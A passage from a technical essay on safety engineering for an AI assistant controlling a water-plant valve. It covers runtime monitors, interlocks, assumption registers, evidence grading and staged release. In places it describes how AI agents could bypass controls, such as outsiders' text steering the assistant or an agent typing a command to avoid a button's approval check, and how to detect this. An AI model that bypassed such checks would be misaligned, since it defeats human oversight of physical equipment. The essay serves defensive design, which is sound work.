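A plant could make the same mistake if its engineers copied the real controller's settings into the simulator, including the network address and password. If the test computer is on the plant's network, a command meant for the simulated valve can then open the real one. The instruction to the model that "this is a simulation" would be false, and good behaviour by the model would not prevent the accident. Before the first run, the engineers should give the simulator its own network and passwords, and cut the power to the real valve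 for the duration of the test. Otherwise, a test command could cause a flood.

### Limits that hold whatever the model commands

A safety limit doesn't have to depend on the model if a simpler device can overrule it. Engineers have several ways to arrange this.

The Simplex architecture combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple, verified backup controller, and a switch between them. The advanced controller may operate the equipment only while the backup could still prevent harm by taking over. At the plant, the assistant is the advanced controller, and the backup can only shut the valve. With the valve fully open and a perfect sensor, the backup can still prevent an overflow from any level up to 92 litres, so the switch has to hand over by that level. The proof covers the backup, the switch and the valve, so the engineers can replace the assistant without repeating the proof.

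A control barrier function adjusts commands instead of taking over. The engineers choose a function *h* that is zero or more in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. They then allow only commands that keep *h* from falling too fast:

*rate of change of h ≥ −α × h.*

For the tank, *h* is the free space in litres. Filling at *f* litres a second reduces it at the same rate, so the condition becomes:

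*f ≤ α × h.*

With *α* at 0.1 per second, the controller allows the full 2 litres a second while at least 20 litres of space remain, 1 litre a second at 10 litres and 0.1 at 1 litre. The level approaches 100 litres more and more slowly but doesn't pass it. If the model's command is full flow with 5 litres of space left, the controller reduces it to 0.5 litres a second. The plant would need a valve that can be set to any flow, since one that is only open or shut cannot follow the rule.

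Delay weakens this guarantee too. If the controller starts to reduce the flow when 20 litres of space remain, the valve responds 4 seconds later, when only 12 litres remain. The rule then permits 1.2 litres a second, but the valve is still passing 2. The engineers can correct for this by subtracting the 8 litres that may enter during the delay:

*f ≤ 0.1 × (h − 8).*

The controller now begins to slow the flow at 28 litres of free space, and the tank fills only to about 92 litres.

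A hardware interlock is a physical device that prevents an unsafe action without relying on the main controller's software. In the tank, a float could rise with the water and cut power to a valve, which a spring then closes. If this takes 1.1 seconds in total, 2.2 litres enter in the meantime, so the engineers could mount the float at 97 litres. This would work even if the controller crashed. A related device, the watchdog, is a hardware timer that intervenes when a program gets stuck and stops resetting it. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires one in nuclear safety systems. It also recommends keeping reliability claims for complex control systems low and achieving the necessary risk reduction by other means, such as simple protection systems.

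An interlock adds the most protection when it shares no parts with the controller it backs up. Suppose the controller fails to stop one fill in 1,000, and the float fails to act one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one fill out of 100,000, or once every 500 days on average at 200 fills a day. But if both devices rely on the same valve, and it jams open in one fill out of 10,000, the tank overflows every 50 days on average from that cause alone, so a second valve would help more than a better float. The engineers must also test the float regularly, because it seldom has to act and limescale could hold it down for months before anyone noticed.

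| | Simplex | Control barrier function | Hardware interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid model of the equipment | how much water can enter before the backup has shut the valve | how each command changes the level | how much water enters after the float rises |
| Trustworthy sensor | a level reading with a known largest error | the same, throughout the fill | a float that moves freely |
| Timing | the switch acts while the backup can still succeed | the controller recalculates often enough and allows for delay | the valve shuts before the tank is full |
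| Authority to stop | the backup can take the valve away from the assistant | every command passes through the check | the float can cut the valve's power |

Authority to stop a process is useful only if stopping is safe. Shutting the tank's valve is usually safe, but it may not be if the tank also cools a machine that needs at least 20 litres. If the controller shut the valve after every suspicious message, an outsider could cut off the cooling water by sending such messages. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2026) argues that security software should account for the physical harm its own restrictions may cause. It proposes separating three permissions that a network block usually removes together: permission for people to see a device's readings, for automatic control to use them, and for the device to send commands. The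 controller could then leave a suspicious sensor's readings out of its calculations and still show them to the operator.

Lotto and colleagues tested their scheme on a standard simulated power grid in which an attacker falsified measurements. In the simulation, taking away a component's authority to send commands could itself have physical consequences. They don't claim that the scheme makes every system safe or consistently improves control.

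### ModelPlex

Simplex and barrier functions work only while the equipment behaves as the engineers modeled it. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives a runtime monitor from a proven model to check whether the real system still matches that model.

The method belongs to KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion. According to Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, engineers have used it to verify obstacle avoidance for ground robots, railway systems and an aircraft collision avoidance system. A safety claim in its logic has the form:

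*P → [α]Q.*

This means that if *P* is true at the start, *Q* is true after every possible run of the system *α*. The description of *α* can include differential equations for the physical part and free choices for anything the engineers don't know or control, such as a language model's commands.

Platzer uses a bouncing ball to show how a proof brings out missing assumptions. Somebody drops a ball from a height *H* and claims that it will always stay between the ground and *H*. This seems obvious, but it is false for a ball that starts with an upward push, or one that leaves the ground faster than it arrived. The proof succeeds once the claim says that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards and that the ball bounces back at the speed at which it landed. (A ball that loses speed would also stay below *H*, but the equal speed keeps the formulas short.)

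For the tank, the claim would be that the level never passes 100 litres if the fill starts at 92 litres or less. In the model, water enters at 0 to 2 litres a second, and the flow stops within 4 seconds of the level passing 92. The proof covers every moment when the assistant might ask for water.

ModelPlex then turns the model around. Given two successive measurements, it asks whether any run of the model could lead from the first to the second. KeYmaera X works out the answer in advance as a piece of arithmetic that the controller can evaluate quickly. In a simplified version with one reading per second, constant sensor error and nobody drawing water, the check during a fill is:

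*0 ≤ new reading − old reading ≤ 2.*

A rise from 70 to 71.8 litres agrees with the model, but a rise to 73 does not, perhaps because the pressure is too high or the sensor is faulty. The monitor doesn't need to identify the cause. Whichever it is, the proof no longer covers what is happening, so the controller shuts the valve.

The check can come too late because the monitor reacts only after a reading falls outside the model. At 3 litres a second, another 12 litres enter while the valve closes. A tank at 73 litres ends at 85, but one that rose from 91 to 94 ends at 106. The engineers therefore need more reserve than the proof requires.

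The monitor also relies on the sensor. If the sensor sticks at 90 litres, every new reading equals the last one. The model permits a flow of zero, so the check passes while the tank overflows. A stricter model could require at least 1 litre a second when the valve is fully open, and a stuck sensor would fail the check within a second. But that model would also stop harmless fills when the pressure is low.

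Platzer reports that the method also works with machine-learned controllers. A learned controller can choose any action that the monitor accepts, and when the model describes a situation poorly, the system steers back towards situations that the model describes well. The engineers verify the model and the monitor, and don't need to analyse the learned controller in full. A new language model at the plant would leave both unchanged, but a new valve would require a new model of the valve.

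### Which assumptions researchers state

Researchers who publish guarantees for physical systems don't always state the assumptions those guarantees depend on. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which combine computers with physical equipment. Of these, 43 concerned verification, 36 control and 25 assurance during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from the papers.

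Li and colleagues gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, 637 in all, and grouped the tags into four categories.

| Category | Share of tags | Example from the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | the tank's level changes only through the valve |
| External constraints | 19.0% | nobody adds water by hand |
| Physical | 18.7% | the valve shuts within 4 seconds |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | the sensor reads at most 5 litres low |

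Safety was the most common guarantee, accounting for 27% of guarantee tags. Assumptions about sensing were rare even where a guarantee clearly depended on measurements, which suggests that many researchers took accurate sensors for granted. In one exception, the researchers proved safety provided that the system misses no more than a fixed number of readings in any period of a given length.

Many safety guarantees also held only for certain starting states. A proof for fills that start at 92 litres or less does not cover a controller that restarts after a power cut with the tank at 96 litres and the valve open. A trial that resets the tank before every run would never include that case.

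Researchers also often treated neural networks as ordinary mathematical functions, without stating which properties of the network their guarantee relied on. If the plant used a network to read the level from a camera image, a proof that assumed the reading was correct would not cover errors caused by fog on the lens. Li and colleagues recommend stating limits on noise, delay and missing readings, and showing how a guarantee changes as those limits loosen.

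The counts describe what researchers wrote, not how engineers build plants. The sample probably contains too much work on models and too little on deployed systems, and page limits may explain some omissions. People assigned the tags by hand and could have tagged an assumption about a sensor as modelling. Still, anyone applying a published guarantee to real equipment will probably have to add assumptions about its sensors.

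### How far proofs reach into the physical world

Engineers disagree about whether proofs can cover much more than a tank and a valve. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to show that they can. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within agreed safety limits. Advanced AI would help people write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a safety specification for it, then search for a proof that the system meets the specification. A small, verified program would check the proof.

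This approach is attractive because a proof can cover an infinite family of starting conditions, which no amount of testing can. Dalrymple planned to finish with a proof of concept in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. The AI system was meant to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations, in a use where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds.

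He also listed three objections that the programme had to overcome:

- nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world;
- even with a specification, training an AI system that provably meets it would cost too much to compete;
- even if such systems existed, the economy would adopt ordinary AI instead.

The first objection is the most fundamental. "The water harms nobody" is much harder to specify than "the tank stays below 100 litres". Dalrymple suggests limiting the probability that somebody suffers an injury they would have avoided if the AI system had done nothing. To calculate this probability for the water plant, the engineers would need a model of the people near the tank, the electrical equipment on the floor and whatever else the water might reach. Teams would have to audit the model because every proof depends on it, and critics can fairly ask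 how an audit would reveal something that nobody had thought of.

The original plan partly allows for this point. It focuses on fields that scientists already understand well, where they can measure what matters and tiny differences at the start do not decide the outcome. It also calls for problems that come in several sizes, from almost trivial to larger than anything practical today. The case for proofs is much stronger in such fields, and monitors such as ModelPlex can catch some cases where the model is wrong. The plan gives little reason to expect a proof soon in other fields.

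The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so a dedicated team to develop the machine learning seemed much less valuable. ARIA cancelled that part and put the £18 million set aside for it into tools for writing and checking proofs. In the second version of the plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow as the tools mature. The plan lists water and wastewater plants among possible later uses. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

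According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in funding. On 4 September 2026 it opened a call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams must state their threat models and assumptions, and a separate red team will attack each system.

ARIA's change of course doesn't show that the critics were right, because it wasn't prompted by a failure of proofs about physical systems. But the demonstration meant to answer the critics is now further off, and a verified piece of software would answer only part of their case. Software runs on hardware that engineers designed to follow exact rules, whereas physical systems are also affected by things nobody designed, such as grit in a valve.

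Ammann acknowledges that the effort of proving has grown steeply with the size of a system, and expects AI to reduce it. As AI takes over more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Anyone who receives a proof from another organisation also needs a reason to believe that it applies to their own system. At the water plant, they would still have to check the largest flow, the longest delay, the sensor's error and every other way for water to enter the tank, even if AI made the proof easier to produce.

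## Deciding what carries over and what must be tested again

The water plant's engineers must decide which of their trial results they can rely on in the deployment. Repeating every test after every change would be slow and expensive, and they would learn nothing new from most of the work. They can repeat fewer tests if they know which assumptions each claim depends on and which of those assumptions the deployment changes.

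### The procedure

Suppose the engineers have analysed the valve controller's program since the trial, so claim 1 now has a proof. They take five steps:

1. State each claim, its class (structural or scope-dependent) and its assumptions. "The assistant is safe" is too vague for this, and claim 3 has to be split, because the fill limit is structural while the sensor's error is a measurement.
2. List what changes in the deployment, including changes the plant doesn't control, such as a supplier's update or a new kind of attacker.
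3. Mark the assumptions that each change touches.
4. Give each claim a verdict.
5. Monitor the assumptions that can fail later.

Let *A(C)* be the assumptions behind claim *C*, and *T* the assumptions that the changes touch. The claim carries over without further work if the two sets have nothing in common:

*A(C) ∩ T = ∅.*

Otherwise, the verdict depends on what kind of claim it is and what evidence exists.

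| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over | no change touches an assumption | claim 1, when more mail arrives in the same mailbox |
| Carries over after a recheck | a change touches an assumption, but the argument still works if the assumption holds | claim 1, when a scheduling program joins the network |
| Must be measured again | the claim is a rate, and its conditions or its mix of cases have changed | claim 2, with a new model |
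| Was never supported | the trial provided no evidence on this point | the sensor's error in claim 3, because the simulated sensor was exact |

The last two verdicts both lead to new tests. For claim 2, the engineers can repeat an existing test and compare the new figure with the old one, but they have no existing test or figure for the sensor, no matter how many clean runs the trial produced.

Step 3 works only for assumptions that someone has written down. If the Ariane 5 team had been told that Ariane 4's unprotected conversion relied on an assumption about horizontal velocity, step 3 would have caught it, because the new trajectory affected that assumption. To estimate how many assumptions are missing, two people can make separate lists. If one lists 20, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the total is roughly 20 × 15/12 = 25. Together they have found 23, so about two are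 missing. The real number is probably higher, since both people are likely to overlook the same obscure assumptions.

### The assumption register

An assumption register lists every assumption behind a safety claim, with the evidence for each and the changes that would invalidate it. Part of the plant's register might look like this:

| Assumption | Claim | Evidence | Changes that reopen it | Check in use |
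|---|---|---|---|---|
| no other route leads to the valve | 1 | search of the network and its drawings | a new program, laptop or remote connection | match every valve movement to a used code |
| the assistant cannot press the approval button | 1 | review of its permissions | a new tool for the assistant | alert on any approval from outside the console |
| the model and its harness are the tested versions | 2 | version numbers in the test record | a supplier's update | log both versions with every action |
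| the sensor reads at most 5 litres low | 3 | none yet for the real sensor | a new sensor, heat or dirt | compare it with a second gauge |
| the valve shuts within 4 seconds | 3 | none yet for the installed valve | wear, repair or a different valve | time every closing |

The entries for claim 1 should also cover people who can change the controller itself. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, propose working out which groups could together cause an action, including through updates, replaced credentials and emergency overrides. When they applied this to a protocol from their own company, the ordinary route needed five separately controlled parties, but a route through certificate replacement needed only three. (The preprint has not had peer review, and it leaves open whether anyone could bypass the protection in a deployed system.)

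At the water plant, an ordinary fill needs the assistant, the operator and the controller, but an engineer who can load a new program onto the controller may not need anyone else. The nuclear regulators' common position requires two people, both able to notice harmful activity, to be present for physical access to a safety system. The water plant could adopt the same rule for updates and add it to the register as an assumption.

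Software can check part of a register automatically. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, describes a machine-readable record for each safety property. It contains an identifier, a description, the metric, the measured value, a link to the evidence and the context in which the value is valid. The evidence includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested file, so an old result cannot be reused for a different model unnoticed. A release program can then block a deployment whose records don't meet a predefined policy.

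Zhao's example of training data shows that a property's class can change too. Whether a dataset contains personal data is a yes-or-no property that can be read from its record. A model trained on that dataset can memorise parts of it, so the corresponding property of the model is how well it resists attacks that try to reveal its training data, which has to be measured. Claim 1 would change class in a similar way if the plant let a model decide which fills need approval. The old proof would then no longer support the claim, even though the claim's wording stayed the same.

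### A guarantee published with its conditions

A computer-use agent can often reach the same result by clicking a button, typing a command or calling another program. If only the button has a check, the agent can avoid it by typing the command. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol that covers every registered route. The agent receives a ticket for one action by one route. Just before the action takes effect, the software checks the route, the permission and the current state again.

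They prove six theorems about this protocol and list nine assumptions, A1 to A9. Each has a counterpart at the water plant.

| | Assumption, in brief | Water-plant counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | the list of routes matches the deployed system exactly | every route to the valve is on the list |
| A2 | the program that checks the list accepts only valid lists | the tool that checks the network plan makes no mistakes |
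| A3 | the software translates each request into its real effect | a command for 10 litres adds 10 litres |
| A4 | identity, permissions, state and time come from reliable sources | the controller has the current level, not an old one |
| A5 | labels and history survive a change of interface | outside text stays untrusted in the maintenance log |
| A6 | the policy gives the same answer whichever interface the request uses | console and scheduler face the same limits |
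| A7 | the final check and the action form a single step | the controller checks a code and uses it up at once |
| A8 | every action leaves a reliable record | the log shows each opening exactly once |
| A9 | an attacker cannot forge or swap tickets and records | nobody can forge an approval code |

Each theorem is listed with the assumptions it needs, so an engineer can trace which theorems are affected when an assumption fails. If someone discovers an unlisted route, A1 is false and three of the theorems no longer apply, including the one that covers the system from end to end. The other three don't depend on A1. One of them, which states that a ticket cannot take effect after the state it was issued for has changed, still applies to every action that goes through the protocol.

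Zhu and Wang also ran 1,732 scenarios through each of two versions of a reference system, and every scenario ended as specified. A simpler set of checks, with one shared policy but no link to the route, the current state or earlier actions, would have handled only 1,440 correctly. The researchers then made 24 faulty versions of the route list and its related settings, and the checking program rejected them all. This test cannot show that another company's list is complete, and Zhu and Wang accept that their result extends to another deployment only if its operators can establish A1 to A9 for themselves.

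Under their instructions, operators must register the system again whenever a command, tool or other part of a route changes. A newly discovered route goes into a new version of the list, and operators may not reinterpret the old proof to include it. The code and test records are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments.

### The weakest-link rule

The verdicts deal with one assumption at a time, but a deployment claim usually needs several kinds of evidence together. Singh and colleagues grade fifteen kinds, including timing, containment and the match between simulation and reality. For a deployment claim *D*, let *Rel(D)* be the kinds whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument, and let *e(d)* be the grade for kind *d*. The highest grade the claim can have is:

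*L(D) = the minimum of e(d) over all d in Rel(D).*

The grades, from best to worst, are:

- Strong: there are documented measurements and records that others can review;
- Moderate: the capability is documented and plausible, but its validation or its records are incomplete;
- Weak: the evidence is partial or indirect, or does not match the conditions that matter most in the deployment;
- Absent: the necessary capability or record does not exist.

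If there is too little public information to choose a grade, they record "Unclear" and treat it as Absent when they judge a claim.

One of their worked cases is a tool-using agent that completes most of its tasks in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with simulated websites and tools. The claim being assessed is that the agent can therefore safely use real accounts. The evidence is rated Strong for records of the agent's actions and for repeatability, but Weak for prompt injection and irreversible effects if the tests left these out. Nothing shows that permission checks would limit the agent's authority over real accounts, so that evidence is rated Absent, and so is the claim as a whole. The tests still support the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the authority it had in the test environment.

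Their robot case concerns a policy that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. The claim is that the robot can safely share a workspace with people. The policy succeeds in simulation, and in a paired comparison the simulator ranks policies much as real robots do. This comparison provides Moderate evidence about ordinary tasks, but the evidence on contact forces, timing and resistance to attack is Weak. The claim takes the lowest of these grades, so it is Weak, and engineers would have to improve all three weak areas to raise it. Only the comparison of policies on ordinary tasks carries over, and only under the paired conditions.

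Both cases are hypothetical, and the grades are the researchers' own judgements. In practice, the rule is useful for deciding what to measure next. At the water plant, another 100,000 simulated fills would not improve the evidence for claim 3 until someone times the real valve.

#### Where the rule can mislead

The grades are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. The minimum also does not reflect how many weaknesses a claim has. Suppose, for illustration, that Strong evidence is right 99% of the time, Moderate 90% and Weak 70%, and that each of two claims needs seven independent pieces of evidence.

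| | Evidence | Grade under the rule | Chance that all seven are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claim | one Weak, six Strong | Weak | 66% |
| Second claim | seven Moderate | Moderate | 48% |

The second claim gets the better grade even though it is more likely to be wrong. Singh and colleagues don't present the grade as a probability of safety, and they warn that even a full set of Strong grades does not prove that the evidence as a whole is sufficient. An engineer can therefore use the rule to reject a claim, but needs a further argument about how the pieces of evidence interact before accepting one.

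Zhao also uses a minimum, in an example where two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 form a group that scores 0.6. This score can be too high, although Zhao calls it conservative. If a system needs two parts, and one works in 80% of cases and the other in 60%, both may work in as few as 40%.

The result also depends on who chooses *Rel(D)*, because an assessor could improve a grade by leaving out the worst evidence. Singh and colleagues require a claim-specific reason for every choice, and do not accept an inconvenient grade as a reason. Changing the design is a legitimate way to shorten the list. If a separate device keeps the tank from overflowing whatever the assistant requests, claim 3 no longer needs evidence of the assistant's accuracy. It needs evidence about the device's own sensor, timing and authority over the valve instead. If both depend on a sensor that an attacker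 can spoof, the evidence about that sensor remains necessary.

### Adding up doubts

Assessors using Assurance 2.0, a method from Bloomfield and Rushby, examine whether the argument is logically sound and how far the evidence supports each part. They also consider which doubts remain and how serious the remaining risks are, rather than expressing confidence only as a single number. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The claim in that part was that an AI system lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks.

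They combined the confidence in each part, *pᵢ*, in two ways. The "sum of doubts" gives a minimum that holds even if the parts are not independent:

*confidence ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ).*

For independent parts, they multiplied:

*confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.*

The fragment had only seven parts, yet each needed 99.3% under either method for the whole to reach 95%. In a case with 50 parts, each would need about 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such figures where the parts depend on judgements about the future. Their calculation applies to an argument that needs every part to be true. Separate lines of argument for the same claim could improve the result.

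Barrett and colleagues obtained the individual figures by having language models play a panel of experts. This procedure is easier to repeat than a meeting of human experts, but repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and different models often make the same mistakes. The researchers found numerical confidence hard to establish, but trying to do so helped them improve the safety case.

The weakest-link rule is quick and needs no invented probabilities, so the plant's engineers can use it to reject claims and choose the next test. Adding up the doubts reveals when many small ones amount to a large one, which a weakest-link grade would not show. If ten assumptions behind claim 3 each carry 2% doubt, for example, the guaranteed confidence is only 80%. Neither method accounts for assumptions that nobody listed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders to find flaws.

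They also suggest prioritizing doubts by how much each one affects overall confidence and the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. At the plant, a possible second route to the valve would come early, because it could defeat claim 1 completely and searching the network for it might take only a day.

### Reusing parts

Engineers rarely want to reassess a whole system because one part has changed. An assume-guarantee contract helps them avoid this by stating what a part needs from its surroundings, *A*, and what it provides in return, *G*:

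*if A holds, then G holds.*

The sensor's contract might guarantee an error of at most 5 litres if the temperature stays below 40°C. The valve's contract might guarantee that the flow stops within 4 seconds if the pressure stays below a limit. The controller's contract assumes both guarantees and a maximum flow of 2 litres a second, and guarantees that the tank never holds more than 100 litres.

A new part with assumptions *A′* and guarantee *G′* can replace the old one without any change to the rest of the argument if it needs no more and provides no less:

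*A ⇒ A′, and where A holds, G′ ⇒ G.*

A sensor with an error of at most 3 litres at temperatures below 45°C passes both tests. The plant may reach 38°C, so a sensor with the same error limit below 30°C does not pass both, although its specification looks better.

Contracts can also depend on each other. Suppose the scheduler sends no duplicate requests as long as the assistant sends none, and the assistant sends none as long as the scheduler doesn't. Both contracts may be correct, and the two programs could still send each other duplicates forever. The engineers have to show that the first request is not a duplicate and that, if no duplicates have been sent so far, the next step doesn't send one. For properties that compare executions, such as noninterference, they also need a theorem that covers the combination.

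ISO 26262 applies a similar idea to a "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier develops before knowing which vehicle will use it. The supplier documents the safety requirements and surroundings it has assumed. The company that installs the part must check those assumptions against its vehicle. If they don't match, somebody must change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference does no harm.

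#### Pre-existing software in nuclear plants

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software sets stricter conditions for pre-existing software, which includes commercial products and parts of earlier systems. For safety systems, the software must go through the same assessment of the final product as newly written software. If its specification is missing, engineers may have to reconstruct it from the program. The plant operator must also:

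- identify the exact version, and take practicable steps to detect changes hidden behind the same version number;
- validate every interface through which people or programs use the software, and show that there is no other way in, even by accident;
- show that functions the plant doesn't need cannot interfere with those it does;
- check that leaving a function unused causes no harm, for instance by removing useful diagnostics.

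The regulators allow evidence from a different version only if an analysis shows that later releases did not affect the relevant parts. If the operator wants to modify the software, its source code and design documents must be available. If the supplier keeps both secret, the plant cannot adapt the part later, even if it works today.

A general assessment can qualify a component in advance for use in many plants, but assessors still have to examine how a particular plant configures and uses the component, and whether that plant has a critical failure of its own to avoid. The same applies to a platform, a common base of hardware and software for several applications. Once engineers integrate a qualified platform into a system, they need to carry out, as early as they can, any security checks that were impossible on the separate parts. For the water plant, a certificate for the valve controller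 would reduce the work on claim 1 but would not show that the plant has no second route to the valve.

The safety demonstration falls under change control. Any change to the system or its environment, including the threats it faces, requires an analysis of how it could affect safety. The regulators want this analysis both when somebody learns of a change and at regular intervals. The regular review matters because attackers can become more capable even if the plant hasn't changed.

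### Planning for changes in advance

A language model may change several times a year, and a full reassessment could take longer than the interval between versions. Medical device regulation addresses a similar problem. Since a change in US law in December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make the changes that fit the plan without a new application for each, but any other significant change needs a new review.

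The water plant could write a plan like this for replacing its message-reading model. The plan might permit a new version from the same supplier if that version reaches an agreed score on fresh test messages in the plant's own harness. It would not cover a model with new tools, or a change from reading mail to reading web pages.

The plan should limit retries. Suppose a model that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the supplier submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The plan should also hold every version to the same fixed standard. If each version may instead be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can reduce the 98% in claim 2 to 93% without breaking the rule.

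Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that an outside company may update a model in ways the system owner cannot control, so the owner cannot freeze the configuration it assessed. They propose updating the safety case with new results from tests and operation throughout the system's life, with separate software for building, checking and storing each version. Evaluators could then trace how the argument changed between versions.

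A case that updates itself is useful only if it includes a way to suspend a claim. For claim 2, the plant could test the running model every day with 200 misleading messages drawn at random from a large collection. A model that catches 98% would miss four on average. If the plant suspends claim 2 whenever the model misses ten or more, it would have about three false alarms a year. If an unannounced update raised the miss rate to 10%, the first daily test afterward would have a more than 99% chance of detecting it. The plant would have to keep adding messages to the collection, because the test cannot detect a weakness to tricks that are not in it.

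### Staged release

Some assumptions can be tested only with real equipment and real users. A staged release lets the plant test a few of them at a time while limiting the harm if one is wrong. Singh and colleagues describe a sequence from recorded data through simulation, real software and real hardware to a supervised trial and continuous monitoring. They want engineers to state which new assumption each stage tests and which new controls limit the consequences.

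| Stage at the water plant | Assumption it tests | Result that stops the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| recorded and test messages, no equipment | each model recognises misleading messages from each kind of source | more misses than the limit set beforehand |
| the whole system with a simulated valve | models and programs behave together as they did separately | one command that reaches the valve without a code |
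| real controller, sensor and valve on a guarded test tank | error, flow and delay stay within their limits | one closing that takes over 4 seconds, or one reading over 5 litres low |
| one real tank, a few sources, approval for every action | operators notice bad proposals at the real pace | more approved bad proposals than the limit |
| all tanks and sources, with monitoring | conditions stay as they were in the tests | any monitored assumption fails |

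Which results stop a stage depends on the class of the claim. A single valve opening without a code is enough to stop the release, because it shows that the proof behind claim 1 doesn't apply to the installed system. Claim 2 needs a limit on the miss rate instead, because a model that catches 98% of messages is expected to miss some.

Later stages do not replace earlier ones, because a field trial cannot reconstruct a software error that nobody logged. Moving to real hardware also requires new tests, since a simulation cannot show how fast a relay responds. Singh and colleagues recommend that engineers send outdated and delayed commands, time the emergency stop, and check that a restart doesn't quietly restore dangerous permissions. A stop command provides no independent protection if it waits in the same blocked queue as the assistant's commands.

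Test settings can also carry over to the larger deployment. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software recommends checking that all software in the real system runs in its intended mode. If the plant's controller accepted a fixed code during the trial to save time, and nobody removed that setting, claim 1 would be false from the first day.

Human review can hide a system's failures during a supervised stage. Suppose the assistant makes 40 bad proposals in a month, the operator rejects 38 and the controller blocks the other two. The log shows no unsafe actions. If the plant then lets software approve some of the fills, the 40 bad proposals matter more than the absence of unsafe actions, because the operator will no longer see every proposal. Singh and colleagues therefore want records that separate what the system achieved alone from what it achieved with human help.

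The engineers should also consult the register when a stage fails. If the valve takes 5 seconds to close, they can repair it, or increase the reserve from 13 to 15 litres and recheck the proof of claim 3. They don't need to retest the language models, because no assumption about the models has changed.

### The verdicts for the water plant

The final table shows the procedure applied to the planned deployment, where the operator still approves every action. If software issued some of the approval codes, claim 1 would also depend on correct labels.

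| Claim | Class | Main assumptions | What changes | Verdict | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsiders' text cannot move the valve without approval | structural | the controller works as designed; no other route exists; codes are safe; the assistant cannot approve | new sources, models and programs; real valve | carries over after a recheck | search for other routes; review of permissions and updates; test of the installed controller |
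| 2. The model recognises 98% of misleading instructions | scope-dependent | same model, harness, kind of source and attacks | two new models; web pages and other sources | must be measured again | test of each model with each kind of source; count of messages that pass every filter |
| 3a. The fill limit prevents an overflow | structural | sensor error, flow and delay stay within limits; no other water enters | the delay rises to 4 seconds | carries over after a recheck | proof with a 13-litre reserve; check for other ways in for water |
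| 3b. The sensor and valve stay within those limits | scope-dependent | same equipment, pressure and wear | real equipment replaces simulated | was never supported | largest error, flow and delay on site; timing of every closing |
| 4a. The software holds each command until the operator approves it | structural | the installed console works as designed | up to 200 requests a day | carries over after a recheck | test of the installed console with many requests waiting |
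| 4b. The operator reads each request with care | scope-dependent | same operators, workload and share of bad proposals | one request every 2.4 minutes | was never supported | test with planted bad proposals at the real pace |
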